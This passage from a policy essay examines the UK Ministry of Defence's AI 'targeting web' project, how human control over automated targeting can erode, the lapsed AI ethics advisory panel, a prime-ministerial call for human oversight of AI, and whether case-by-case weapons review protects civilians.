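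The first version is more modest. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, said in January that it would digitise selected targeting processes (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes the web as a decision support system for human operators and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a warship detects drones approaching a British base and destroys some of them. The data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot down the rest. In the other, which ends before anyone has decided to fire, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby.

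In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that slides about the project, released under freedom of information, described it as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Whether this is compatible with human control depends on which steps run by default. Software can collect images, compare them, pass on a location and suggest a weapon without deciding to attack. If a person still makes that decision, the web is not an autonomous weapon system, however much of the earlier work it automates.

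Automating the earlier steps still affects the decision to fire. Suppose software processes 1,000 detections and gets 20 wrong. It refers the 50 with the lowest confidence scores to analysts, who correct the 8 mistakes among them. The other 12 mistakes go forward among 950 detections that no analyst has examined. An officer deciding whether to fire may see the same confident label on all 950. A fresh drone image could help the officer catch some of the 12, but the label alone would give little reason to reject any of them. "Human by exception" works well only if the software reliably flags the detections it is likely to get wrong.

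If the phrase also covered firing, the web could attack unless something prompted a person to step in. Even this might not breach the 2022 policy, because the ministry accepts parameters set in advance as human involvement. A standard that could permit either version does not limit much by itself, so the rules for each weapon connected to the web would have to provide the real limit.

RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, criticises another of the project's principles, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". In passages quoted by UK Defence Journal, the researchers argued that this is a misunderstanding of safeguards, which slow an attack by adding steps. They are right about checks made during an attack, but lawyers who have already marked the hospitals and schools in an area may save a commander time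 later. If a new doubt then arises, checking it will still take time, and a team ordered never to slow the tempo might skip the check.

The same researchers expected that in a large war, ministers and senior officers would have to leave most strike decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. They wanted senior people to become more comfortable with risk, or at least to set more precise targeting parameters. Defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the project, although RUSI says it kept its independence. The advice to be more precise is useful even to someone who doubts the case for speed, because a junior officer cannot apply "context-appropriate" consistently without knowing what the context requires.

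### The ethics panel stops meeting

The Bureau also reported that the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel had not met since December 2025. The ministry says the panel brings experts together several times a year. According to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the meeting on 3 December was the panel's eleventh and its first since February. Members asked to meet more often, and the secretariat agreed to plan a regular schedule.

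Their discussion that day was directly relevant to the targeting web. Members warned that AI might give people fewer opportunities to influence a system's output, and they wanted the ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. They also feared that legal and ethical checks might gradually come to follow the technology's requirements, leaving human judgement less central. But the panel also discussed giving more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI.

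Although the panel never had the power to stop a weapon, the break in its meetings removed one of the few forums where people such as Richard Moyes of Article 36 could question officials about their plans and the public could later read a summary.

### Burnham's statement on human control

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was mainly concerned with AI that improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

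Nothing on that list alters the 2022 weapons policy. The ministry has said throughout that its policy keeps weapons under meaningful human control, so officials can endorse Burnham's principle without changing what they do. To change the policy, ministers would have to withdraw the option of relying on parameters alone, or say which weapons and places that option does not cover. The government was also expanding its military plans. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

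The compact could matter indirectly. If Britain asks other countries to accept independent checks on AI, they may ask who independently checks British weapons.

### Is case-by-case review a safeguard?

Drone Wars UK has called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", Computer Weekly reported. Its director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting significantly erodes human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American estimate that an AI system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared that work equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. Not all of these would be decisions to fire, but few people could examine much evidence in that time.

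Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* also draws on the 2026 campaign against Iran. It quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts was done in days, and that people had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. Strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed over 150 people, mainly children, and reports attribute them to human error. The strikes are a reason not to treat human approval as proof of human control, but they are not evidence that Britain's policy has failed, because Britain's rules did not govern them.

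The ministry's best defence is that the details of each decision matter much more than the vagueness of the general phrase. No single sentence could sensibly govern both a ship's gun and a drone over a city. A review of one weapon can be far stricter and more exact than a treaty, because the reviewers know its sensors, its test results and where the force intends to use it. They can require a data link, cap the search at ten minutes or refuse approval. The ministry describes weapons reviews as iterative and says an update that materially changes a weapon requires a new one. It also relies on training, targeting procedures, monitoring during use and investigations afterwards.

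This is a good argument for having reviews, and a fixed rule without them would probably work worse. But a review protects civilians only if reviewers can reject a weapon and have a standard for doing so. IHL provides that standard for legal compliance. The ministry has published relevant factors and a process for human involvement beyond what the law requires, but no minimum that a weapon must meet. A ministry officer may be able to check a particular munition against its instructions, but a member of Parliament cannot tell whether those instructions are strict.

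Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew that a munition stopped searching after 30 minutes could hide until then. The ministry could still publish how many AI-enabled weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected or restricted, and the kinds of place where it requires real-time supervision. It gave the Lords committee private briefings during the inquiry, and it could use the same method to show a parliamentary committee the full conditions for one weapon and records of whether commanders had kept to them.
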